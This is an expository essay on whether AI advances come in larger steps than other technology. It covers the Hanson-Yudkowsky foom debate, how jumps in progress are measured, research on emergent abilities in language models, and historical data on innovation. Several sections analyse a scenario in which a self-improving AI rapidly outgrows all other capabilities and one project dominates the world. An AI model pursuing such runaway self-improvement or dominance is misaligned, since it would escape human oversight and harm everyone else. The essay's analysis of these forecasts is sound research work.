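# Whether AI progress comes in larger steps than other technological progress

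## The dispute over lumpy progress

Progress in a field is lumpier when more of the total gain comes from a few advances that are large for that field, and smoother when more of it comes from many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since the 1990s over whether progress in artificial intelligence is lumpier than progress in other technology. Hanson expects AI to advance as most things do, through many modest improvements by many people. Yudkowsky thinks a few deep insights, or a machine that improves itself, could put one project far ahead of all others.

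The dispute is over whether AI has more large advances, or larger ones, than steam engines, drugs or computer chips. A large advance in AI does not settle this, because every field has some.

### Measuring unevenness

Suppose two fields each gain 100 units of performance in ten steps. The first gains 10 units in every step, while the second gains 5 in nine of the steps and 55 in the other, so a single advance supplies more than half of its total gain.

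The Gini coefficient, which economists use mostly for incomes, can measure how uneven each field's steps are. It runs from 0, where all items are equal, towards 1, where one item has everything. It equals the average difference between all pairs of items (counting each pair in both orders, and each item with itself) divided by twice the mean. In the even field every difference is zero, so the Gini is 0. In the uneven field 18 of the 100 pairs match the big step with a small one and differ by 50, so the average difference is 9. Dividing that by twice the mean, which is 20, gives a Gini of 0.45.

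Real fields have thousands of advances, and their sizes usually follow a skewed curve, often a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. This distribution tends to arise when size is the product of many independent factors, such as how hard a problem was, how many people have it and how well the solution works. The variance of the logarithm, σ², measures how widely the sizes vary. When σ² is 1, the largest tenth of advances makes up about 39% of the total, and the Gini coefficient is 0.52. When σ² is 4, those figures rise to about 76% and 0.84.

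A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are common enough to make up much of the total. The standard example is the power law, in which the share of items larger than x is proportional to 1/x^a, for some fixed exponent a. When a is 3, the largest tenth of items holds about 22% of the total; when a is 1.1, it holds about 81%. People who agree that advances follow a power law can therefore still disagree about whether the largest ones account for most of the progress.

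### From a mailing list to the 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about lumpy progress before the debate that made their dispute known. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, answered a mailing-list message from Hanson, who had argued that if half a dozen big insights made up most of AI progress, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that is plainly false, Hanson concluded, many little insights that take years to pick up must matter. Yudkowsky replied that general relativity fits into two sentences and still takes years to understand, so a short statement can hold one very large insight. They also drew opposite lessons from the career of Doug Lenat, who had built EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, and then turned to Cyc, a huge hand-entered store of common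 knowledge. Hanson accepted Lenat's view that the field had already made most of its big gains, while Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had made little progress.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which the two men argued the question at length, most of them from November and December 2008, when they shared a blog. "Foom" is the scenario in which one AI system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world's capabilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky says that by "fast" he means weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

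Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly use a set of tools to improve those same tools until it can emerge and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use such tools to build better ones. Engelbart saw the future of computing earlier and in more detail than almost anybody, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones build up across a large community of makers and users. He then asked why a small team of AI minds should fare better than UberTool.

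Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most over how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this a chance of less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to be giving it more than 10%. Both men thought that machine intelligence itself would more likely than not arrive within a century.

Yudkowsky's main argument was about self-improvement. He described both natural selection and human thought as optimization processes, which find rare good designs in a vast space of possible ones. He argued that through nearly all of history, the optimizer stayed fixed while its products improved. Evolution made better cats without being redesigned by them, and people made better science with the brains they already had. He thought the few exceptions, such as sex in biology and writing among humans, had each sped up the progress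 that followed. An AI able to rewrite its own design would have no such fixed part, he argued. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and he expected its progress either to stall or to keep accelerating.

Insight was another source of sudden gains in his account. Calculus made a huge range of problems easier to solve at once, and programmers who understood something comparable about intelligence might gain "discontinuous advantages" over those who did not. Hanson replied that the scope of insights probably follows something like a power law, with many narrow insights and a few broad ones. That description is fair, but it does little to rebut the argument without an exponent to specify how rare the broad insights are.

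Yudkowsky later summed up the division differently. His 2017 essay for MIRI, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, was prompted by a Go program that had learned without human games. In it, he recalled that he had thought the architecture of a mind mattered a lot, while Hanson had emphasised accumulated knowledge and specialised components from a whole economy of AI companies.

### Why a lump could decide the race

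After a live rematch, Hanson reduced the dispute in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Suppose there are many such insights, and an AI must be rebuilt to use each one. One team finds a powerful insight and builds a machine around it. If the gain is large enough, that machine searches for further insights better than all the other teams combined, even if they share their results. It finds the next one, is rebuilt, and extends its lead. After a few weeks, it knows more than the rest of the world.

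Hanson sets aside the advantages that any computer has over a brain, such as speed and easy copying, because every competing team has them too. A team's lead then depends on the size of the improvements that only it has. If a typical insight improves a system by about one percent, the team that finds it is ahead by that much for a while, but the others combine their own improvements and soon pass it. He therefore thinks lumpiness decides whether one project could leave all others behind. *Lumpiness*, a wiki entry on his use of the word, quotes him as saying that unusually lumpy progress is the main reason he understands for expecting AI to advance in one place.

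Hanson's own earlier posts show that the size of the steps is not all that matters. In 2008 he listed some fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a market gets ahead of the rest. Lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, widens the gap. Information leaks, shared standards and the need to buy inputs from one another all narrow it. He thought farming and industry had spread their gains more widely than earlier transitions because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a few entries, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input.

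### Three claims under one word

People who call progress lumpy may mean that advances differ greatly in size, that performance jumps above its trend, or that one developer gains a long lead. Each of these can occur without the others, and only the first is lumpiness in the strict sense. A jump above trend is a discontinuity, measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. A lead is the distance between one developer and the next.

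A field's performance curve can look smooth even when its advances are very unequal. Suppose a field makes 10,000 advances a year, and 100 of them account for half the gain. If those 100 are of similar size and arrive evenly through the year, each contributes half a percent of the year's progress, or about two days' worth. If everyone also publishes immediately, nobody gains a lead.

Yudkowsky gave an example, though for another purpose, of a sudden jump that required no single large advance. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction died away if each fission caused fewer than one new fission on average, and sustained itself at one or more. Layer 57 was much like layer 56, but it allowed the pile to pass this threshold. The reaction then doubled every two minutes, at an average of only 1.0006. *Lumpiness*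 points out that AI could jump in the same way, since many small insights might do little until one more crosses a threshold. If every laboratory had the plans, all of them would cross it at about the same time.

A firm can build a long lead without any large or sudden advance. Suppose one firm makes ten equal improvements a year and its rival makes eight, and both keep their work secret. After five years the leader is ten improvements ahead, which is fifteen months of work at the rival's pace.

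Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. Citation counts, which Hanson later proposed as a test, are evidence of how large advances are, but hardly of who holds a lead. Similarly, Yudkowsky's self-improving machine could in principle improve at a runaway pace through small steps, provided that they came quickly and helped it find more. Finding that AI progress is no lumpier than other technological progress would therefore rule out one route to foom, but not this one.

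### Hanson's default

Robin Hanson states his starting point most fully in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. He said the most reasonable default is to assume that future AI progress will look like past progress in computer science, and even in other technical fields. He reads the research as showing that most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional larger one. As an example, he gave the record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The curve is not exactly smooth, but its biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total rise.

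The default matters for warning time as well as for leads. Suppose the expected wait for some level of AI is 200 years (a figure Hanson used for illustration). If all the progress arrives in one piece, the chance of reaching that level is about 1 in 200 every year, including next year. If it comes in many small pieces, the arrival date might differ from the estimate by 10% either way, and people would see it coming.

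In 2008 Hanson argued that it was up to Yudkowsky to show that a single, suddenly superpowerful AI was more likely than it would otherwise seem. He reasoned that his own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where many researchers had tried them on many different events, while Yudkowsky's were largely his own and few others had used them. An impressive program is not enough to show this, because other technologies have had impressive moments too. That would take evidence that large steps account for a bigger share of total progress in AI than in other technologies, or a good reason to expect that they will.

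Hanson accepted that the default might not hold. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the long historical series of growth rates behind his forecasts failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that between a quarter and a half.

### Reasons to reject it

Yudkowsky first objected to the method of forecasting from past cases. He wrote that past cases are a good guide when a new case has the same underlying causes, as one more building project does, but not when those causes have changed. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, held while human engineers did the work at human speed. If minds that run a million times faster replaced them, the old curve would no longer be a reason to expect the old rate. He declined to estimate the new rate, saying only that it ought to be higher. He also objected to the choice of comparisons, arguing that putting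 human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category assumes most of the conclusion before anyone looks at the data.

That objection is reasonable, but it counts against confident forecasts in both directions. Hanson replied by testing Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the optimizing process itself matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson estimated that the three increases were of similar size. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates, and that population and output are poor measures of what optimization achieves. This answer protects the theory from Hanson's test but leaves it with little support from the historical record.

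The comparison of humans with chimpanzees is stronger evidence for lumpy progress. The two species are close relatives, but only humans came to dominate the planet. Hanson attributed this to culture: humans became somewhat better at learning from one another, and culture is of little use until enough of it has accumulated. In the AI Impacts interview, he said that watching, imitating and fine control of the hands were among the abilities that had each improved modestly. If he is right, there was no great leap in brain design, but small changes still crossed a threshold and put humans hopelessly far ahead of their relatives. He thought the lead was so large because chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor trade with them, whereas second movers in farming and industry had done well. By this reasoning, the size of a lead in AI would depend heavily on how easily competitors can copy the leader.

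Intelligence may still turn out to be simple. Hanson conceded in the same interview that someone could accept the record of small advances and answer that researchers have not yet reached the "mother lode". If the core of intelligence has only ten pieces, each is big, whereas hardly any of 100,000 pieces could be. He thinks people find the small number plausible because they picture intelligence as something like mathematics, with a few elegant principles, although firms and living things rely on large collections of specialised tools. In 2011 he had added that most successes in AI came from using cheaper hardware to run old methods with more computation, and from systems such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson that combined many small contributions. Those examples predate the large neural networks of the following decade, and they cannot show what AI researchers have yet to find.

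## What counts as a single big step

Comparing steps in AI with steps in other technology requires a way to measure a step and a rule for where it begins and ends. Both choices can greatly change the answer, even when everyone agrees on the data.

### Measuring a jump in years

To express a jump in years of earlier progress, researchers fit a trend to the earlier results, extend it to the date of the new one, and measure how far the new result lies above it. They then divide that gap by the earlier yearly rate:

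discontinuity in years = (new result − trend value at that date) ÷ earlier yearly rate

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, gives an example in which the record is 600 units, progress has been 2 units a year, and a new record of 800 is set five years later. The trend predicted 610, so the new record is 190 units above it, a discontinuity of 95 years at the previous rate. AI Impacts counts jumps of at least 10 years as substantial and those of at least 100 as large. Catching up to the trend doesn't count, so a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero.

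The result depends heavily on the trend. Suppose the record in this example had stood at 500 units fifty years before it reached 600, and at 540 units ten years before. A straight line through the whole period rises by 2 units a year, but a line through the last ten years rises by 6. An exponential trend grows by a fixed percentage each year, so the same calculation uses the logarithms of the results. The four possible trends give these discontinuities for the same new record:

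| Start of the trend | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty years before the 600-unit record | 95 years | 74 years |
| Ten years before the 600-unit record | 28 years | 22 years |

AI Impacts' researchers made this choice by judgement, using a few rules of thumb. They assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly showed something else, and leaned towards the exponential when in doubt. After one jump they kept forecasting at the old rate, and they usually started a new, faster trend at the third data point of faster growth. Using another kind of curve can change the result even more. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the steamship *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens towards a fixed date. For this reason AI Impacts calls a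 jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

Counting in years also makes it harder for a fast-moving field to show a large jump. If performance doubles every year, a result must beat the trend by a factor of about 1,000 to be ten years ahead. If performance doubles every twenty years, a factor of 1.4 is enough. A field such as AI, where many measures rise quickly, could therefore have few ten-year discontinuities and still get much of its progress from a few advances. For this reason, it is useful to also measure how much of the total progress comes from the largest steps.

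### A jump or a faster pace

A discontinuity raises the level of performance once, after which progress may return to its old rate, while an acceleration raises the rate. Suppose a field has been gaining 2 units a year. A sudden extra gain of 20 units puts it ten years ahead of its trend, and if the old rate resumes, it stays ten years ahead. If the rate instead rises to 6 units a year, the field is also ten years ahead after five years, but its lead over the old trend keeps growing.

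A sudden jump and an acceleration can look the same when there are few measurements. If nobody measures the accelerating field during those five years, it appears to gain 30 units at once, and the formula gives a ten-year jump even though the gain was gradual. Only frequent measurements before and after the event can distinguish the two.

A jump and a faster rate of progress can occur together or separately. According to AI Impacts, a superconductor discovered in 1987 put the record temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the yearly rate of improvement also rose about fourteenfold. The first jet-propelled car put the land speed record less than ten years ahead of trend, but the record began rising much faster soon afterward. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on AI risk, makes the same distinction for "takeoff", the rise of AI to far beyond human ability, which could be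 fast without being discontinuous. It argues that the main change in the case for AI risk is that people have lost confidence in a discontinuous takeoff. People can thus expect very rapid AI progress and still agree with Hanson about lumps.

### Papers, ideas, releases and approaches

A single big step could be a paper, an idea, a model release or a whole approach, such as deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The number of big steps in the same history depends on which of these units we count.

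Suppose 100 ideas add 100 units to a field's performance. Ninety of them add half a unit each, and the other ten add 5.5 units each. Laboratories combine the ideas into ten releases, each with one large idea and nine small ones, so every release adds ten units. Someone who counts each idea as a step finds that the steps are uneven, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45, and that the largest each supply 5.5% of the gain. Someone who counts releases finds ten equal steps that each supply 10%. If all the ideas belong to one approach, someone who counts approaches finds a single step that supplies the whole gain.

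Grouping several advances into one step makes each step a larger share of the total. It often also makes the steps more similar in size, because large and small ideas average out. A fair comparison between AI and other technology has to use the same unit for both. If deep learning counts as a single huge step, it should be compared with steam power as a whole rather than with one improvement to a locomotive.

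The best unit depends on what the count is for. Hanson's argument about leads is about what one team has that its rivals lack, so the natural unit is everything in that team's latest system. His argument about insights is about ideas, but citation counts use papers, and a paper may contain several ideas or only part of one.

Two advances are especially hard to separate when each makes the other more useful. Suppose a system scores 100, and either of two ideas alone would raise its score to 105, but both together would raise it to 130. Whichever idea is added second seems to contribute 25 points, and removing either one from the finished system lowers the score by 25. The two removals add up to 50 points, although the total gain was only 30. Neither adding the ideas in sequence nor removing them one at a time gives each a fair share of the credit.

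Hanson told AI Impacts that a big insight needs many small ones, and that these smooth the overall pace of progress. If the small insights take a decade to arrive, performance climbs throughout that decade, although none of the gains would have happened without the big one. It seems reasonable to count two advances as one step when neither is worth much alone and they come into use together. By that rule, the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, may be one step or several, depending on what its parts achieve separately.

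Hardware and spending raise a similar problem. Suppose a new model uses ten times as much computation in training as the last one, and better methods make each unit of computation three times as effective. The model performs as well as the old methods would have with 30 times the computation. Because the two gains multiply, we can compare them by their logarithms, which attribute about a third of the step to better methods. Only that third is relevant to whether AI depends on a few deep insights, but a forecast of what the new model can do should include the whole step.

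Spending can produce a large step almost by itself. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship of that size was worth building. Researchers can count the effect of spending or exclude it, but they must treat the earlier trend the same way. If they compare an expensive system with a trend built from cheap ones, they will mistake the effect of extra money for the effect of new insight.

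### Jumps that come from the measure

Suppose an AI system has to get ten steps in a row right, and one error ruins the task. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10. Modest gains per step then produce large gains on the task:

| Success per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task with at least an even chance of success |
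|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 68 steps |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the general rule that a model's chance of success falls to s when the task is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps long. The rule assumes that p, the accuracy on each step, stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. The first assumption failed when they gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked for a running total as more words arrived. Accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect of earlier errors. The table therefore shows roughly how errors compound, and real systems may do better or worse.

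Pass marks can create an even sharper jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that rises gradually with the logarithm of a model's scale, and a test result that is 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, although the hidden score rises no faster there than before.

One of Hanson's readers used the atomic bomb to make a related objection. The first bomb depended on many small improvements, none of which gave a working weapon on its own. The greatest yield of any nuclear device therefore stayed at zero until the improvements were combined, when it rose to about 20 kilotons of TNT.

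Like Fermi's reactor, the bomb shows that small advances can produce a sudden jump. It is weak evidence against Hanson's view of innovation, because even in the objection, the bomb is the product of many small advances. Yield was also a poor measure of the project's progress. Engineers could have tracked the supply of bomb material or the strength of the chain reaction, both of which improved before anything exploded.

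The jump in explosive power was so large because fission releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive, so even a crude bomb would have been far above the old trend. AI Impacts estimates that the jump in energy per unit of weight equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but found no clear gain in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aircraft had been getting faster for years before one could fly far enough to cross without stopping, so the record reflected all those gains at once. Anyone arguing that AI will jump in a similar way would need to show both that there is a threshold and that crossing it would make a great deal more capability available at once.

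### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, the argument about measures became a dispute over language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance on such a task stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above that level, so nobody could predict the rise by extending the results of small models. In one test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they used about 2 × 10²² computing operations in training, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³.

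Another of their examples shows how poorly experts could predict these abilities. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar architecture and several times as much training computation.

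Wei and colleagues themselves warned that tests that require an exact answer can hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that a finer measure of how well models predicted the right answer improved while the ordinary scores stayed near random. They still thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

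Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of measure causes most such jumps. Text prediction improves smoothly and regularly as models get larger, so the chance p of getting any single token (a word, part of a word or a digit) right should also rise smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and must match exactly, accuracy is roughly p raised to the power L, as in the ten-step task. But the number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p), which falls without a sharp bend as p rises.

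"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using multiplication and addition problems given to the GPT-3 family. Scoring the same answers by the number of errors in each turned the jumps into steady improvements. Larger sets of questions also showed that the small models' accuracy had been above zero all along. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of 200, so its later progress seems to start from zero.

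Schaeffer and his co-authors also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had found in it appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. That figure alone is weak evidence, since those two scores may be very common. In a more direct test, the LaMDA models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answer.

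Other researchers then found jumps that remained when they changed the measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two large collections of exam questions, one of them the widely used MMLU, performance began to improve only after a model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. The same pattern appeared in accuracy, the probability given to the right option, and the Brier score, which had removed the jumps in LaMDA. The studies used different models and tasks, so both findings may be correct.

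In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into one group that had learned to add long numbers and another that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trains only one model at each size may get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and see a sudden jump. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the choice of metric did not create the difference between them.

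The same team found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its last layers and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. Much of that split came from whether the model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, which is a modest skill. Repeating the experiment from scratch with very large models would cost too much, so this work doesn't show how often they would split the same way.

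More recent work has looked for the cause of sudden gains inside the networks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters during training. The models learned skills such as continuing a repeated sequence suddenly, and at different times depending on their random starting point. Each gain coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens a model uses. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the gain, that version gained most of the skill. Larger models learned these patterns earlier on average and more reliably. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures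 during training.

These experiments suggest that not every jump is a product of scoring, although they mostly concern small models and narrow skills. Results on ordinary benchmarks also support this. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that task performance followed no predictable curve in most cases, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Some of the remaining tasks get worse with scale or have no clear trend instead of showing jumps. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that well-chosen measures remove some but not all of this irregularity.

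Even a real jump of this kind is limited evidence about lumpy progress. The 2022 graphs plot performance against training computation, and neighbouring models on them can differ tenfold in computation. Developers may take years to make an increase of that size, or they may make it in a single release. The jumps also require no new idea, because the larger model can use the same method as the smaller one. All these studies concern neural networks, so they cannot show that thresholds are more common in AI than in other technology.

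### When a threshold matters in practice

A jump on an all-or-nothing measure matters when people need the whole result. Suppose a finished ten-step task is worth $100, and each failure costs $50 to fix. At 80% success per step, using the system loses about $34 per task on average. At 90% it earns about $2, and at 99% about $86. Many customers could sensibly ignore the system for years and then all adopt it within a short time, even though its accuracy per step had improved steadily. Sinha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to investment, arguing that if an AI system's value lies in the length of the tasks it can finish, shrinking gains on short tests may hide large gains in value.

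Finer measures can still give people warning. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way to make a hard benchmark easier, for instance by giving a model part of the solution or more attempts. Weak models that fail the original test can then show some progress, which researchers use to predict how larger models will do. The paper suggests the method could help predict emergent abilities on long tasks, though its evidence so far concerns simpler predictions.

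A threshold can also exaggerate the distance between competitors. In the example above, a system that gets 99% of steps right earns more than twice as much per task as one that gets 95% right, even if the weaker system is only a few months behind.

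## How uneven ordinary innovation is

Hanson's default depends on his claim that most innovation comes in small steps. The locomotive curve he described to AI Impacts is weak evidence for this. He recalled it from memory, didn't specify whether it showed speed or energy efficiency, and named no dataset. The curve also begins with locomotives already running, so it leaves out what may be the largest step, putting a steam engine on rails.

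Economists have tested the claim more carefully. Studies that trace falling costs to particular changes mostly support Hanson, but studies that estimate what individual inventions earned seem to contradict him.

### Cost savings inside a plant

Some of the best evidence that small improvements add up comes from rayon, an artificial fibre made from plant cellulose. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) used thirty years of detailed cost records from several DuPont rayon plants, much of the company's investment data, and the knowledge of its staff. He separated savings from better techniques from those due to larger-scale production, and found that technical change explained a very high proportion of the rise in productivity. Minor technical changes together produced about 80% of the fall in cost per unit.

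That leaves about 20% of the savings for everything else, including major changes that could still be large individually. Suppose a plant made 100 minor changes and five major ones, and the major ones supplied all of that 20%. Each major change would have saved five times as much as a minor one (4% of the total against 0.8%). Hanson's description fits this well. But these plants were already making rayon when the records began, so the total doesn't include the invention of the fibre itself.

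Kenneth Knight found something similar in early computers, a closer comparison for AI. In 1963 he measured the performance of general-purpose machines and attributed their advances to many small improvements by designers who understood electronics.

Oil refining gives a more even split. Refiners "crack" the heavy, low-value molecules in crude oil into lighter ones to make petrol. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced nine cracking processes introduced between 1913 and 1950. The 1913 process used heat and pressure, but operators had to shut the equipment down every day or so to clean it. Four processes that could run continuously followed between 1920 and 1922. In 1936 the French inventor Eugene Houdry added a catalyst, a substance that promotes the reaction, and three more catalytic processes followed by 1950.

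Refiners spent much of the 1920s enlarging and improving the plants they already had. Enos judged that these improvements mattered as much as the new processes by almost any measure, including lower costs and higher output, except originality. This is less favourable to Hanson than the rayon figure, because it attributes half of the gain to a few steps. Still, no single step need have been very large. If the same split held from 1913 to 1950, the nine processes would each have supplied between 5% and 6% of the total gain on average.

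The large ideas in refining also took a long time to reach the plants. Three inventors separately thought of continuous cracking around 1909, but no refinery ran such a process commercially until 1920. Across the nine processes in Enos's table, the median time from earliest invention to first commercial use was 13 years.

It is hard to say how much of a later gain is due to the original idea. Fluid catalytic cracking, in which a powdered catalyst behaves like a liquid, was no more profitable than existing processes when it appeared in 1942. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, its potential emerged over the next fifty years through a series of improvements, none of them equal to the original concept. The gains depended on both the concept and the improvements, so cost records alone are not enough to divide the credit between them.

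### What inventions earn

Financial returns are far more uneven than cost savings. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff, 2000) compared eight collections of inventions and innovations, including patents, new drugs and start-up companies. The most valuable tenth accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total return, depending on the collection.

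If the returns were lognormal, these shares would correspond to a σ² of about 1.5 in the least uneven collection and about 7.6 in the most uneven. The top 1% would then hold about 14% of the value in the former and about 67% in the latter.

The largest inventions may matter even more than a lognormal curve suggests. In *The Size Distribution of Innovations Revisited*, Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen (2007) studied citations to European and American patents, patent holders' estimates of value, and Harvard's income from licences. Most of each distribution looked roughly lognormal, but the top end declined more slowly, as a power law does. They estimated an exponent of about 3 to 5 for citations and about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns.

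When the exponent is 3, patents with twice as many citations are eight times as rare, but when it is 1, patents with twice the value are only twice as rare. An exponent of 1 also makes the theoretical average infinite, so the total value of a collection depends mainly on whether it includes one of the most valuable inventions.

Citations are therefore spread much more evenly than money, at least for patents. Hanson later proposed using citations to compare AI with other fields, which requires citation data for those fields too, rather than earnings. Even if a few papers held only a modest share of citations, a few inventions could still account for a large share of the monetary value.

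### How both findings can be true

A few patents can hold most of the value of a company's portfolio even when small improvements produce most of a plant's savings. Suppose a company owns 100 patents, of which ninety are worth $100,000 each and ten are worth $9 million each. The ten valuable patents make up about 91% of the total value. One of them covers a process that cuts the cost of a product from $100 to $80. Over the following years, the people who run the plant make 60 small changes, each of which cuts the current cost by 1%, bringing it down to about $44. The patented process produced $20 of the $56 saving, or about 36%, and the small changes produced the rest.

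Nobody patented any of those 60 changes, so they aren't in the list of patents. The list does include dozens of ideas that hardly anyone used and that don't appear in the plant's cost records. Patent studies therefore tend to miss small successes and count many near-failures, and both tendencies make a few winners look more dominant.

Differences in market size widen the gap further. A method that saves $20 a ton is worth $20 million a year to an industry that makes a million tons a year, but only $20,000 to one that makes a thousand. An engineer might consider two such methods equally good, although one is worth a thousand times as much.

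Hanson's claim is well supported for the cost of a product once its basic design exists, but too strong for the returns on inventions, which are already very uneven in ordinary innovation. For AI, the rayon and refining studies are the better guide to how steadily the performance of an existing kind of system will rise, and patent returns to what a single idea might earn its owner.

### Jumps in the history of technology

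Studies of costs and patents seldom show how suddenly performance rose. AI Impacts looked for sudden rises directly, collecting about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly through a public bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. Its researchers then searched for historical data on measures that each technology might have affected, avoiding measures that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They set many candidates aside for lack of data, and at the end of 2019 they had not finished examining around fifty suggestions.

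AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books. It counted 88 jumps that each equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 that equaled at least a hundred years. Twenty of the trends had at least one of these jumps, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more.

Most of these jumps are less impressive than they seem, because the earlier trend was too noisy or sparse to give a firm forecast. Only 14 both equaled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate and clearly departed from an established trend. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, because some events affected more than one trend. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic set records for both passengers and military payloads.

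Grace (2020) describes the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history*. One was the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which in 1858 put the speed of a short message 2,085 years ahead of its trend. Until then, a message from New York to London had taken more than a week by ship. The gain was limited, because the cable worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

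Nuclear weapons were another large jump. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half to about twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The project that developed them cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

People still disagree about how to interpret this case. In *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer argued that the physics of fission did not fully explain the suddenness, since making enough uranium and plutonium was part of the progress too. A critic objected to choosing the time window and metric to fit a narrative. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to choosing energy per kilogram because it shows a jump.

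The oldest of the ten events is the Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt in about 2650 BC. The record height for a structure had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres, and this pyramid raised it to 62.5 metres. Four more record-breaking pyramids followed within about a century, the tallest 146.5 metres high. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### How much the jumps contributed

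Clear jumps worth a century or more of progress accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, and 38% in trends that had at least one. They occurred about once per thousand years in a trend and made up about 1.4% of new data points.

The 14% gives Hanson some support, because the researchers chose these trends for looking likely to jump, and most of the progress still came in other ways. But the remaining 86% includes jumps of 10 to 99 years and larger jumps in unclear trends, so not all of it came from small steps. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, though still not that common.

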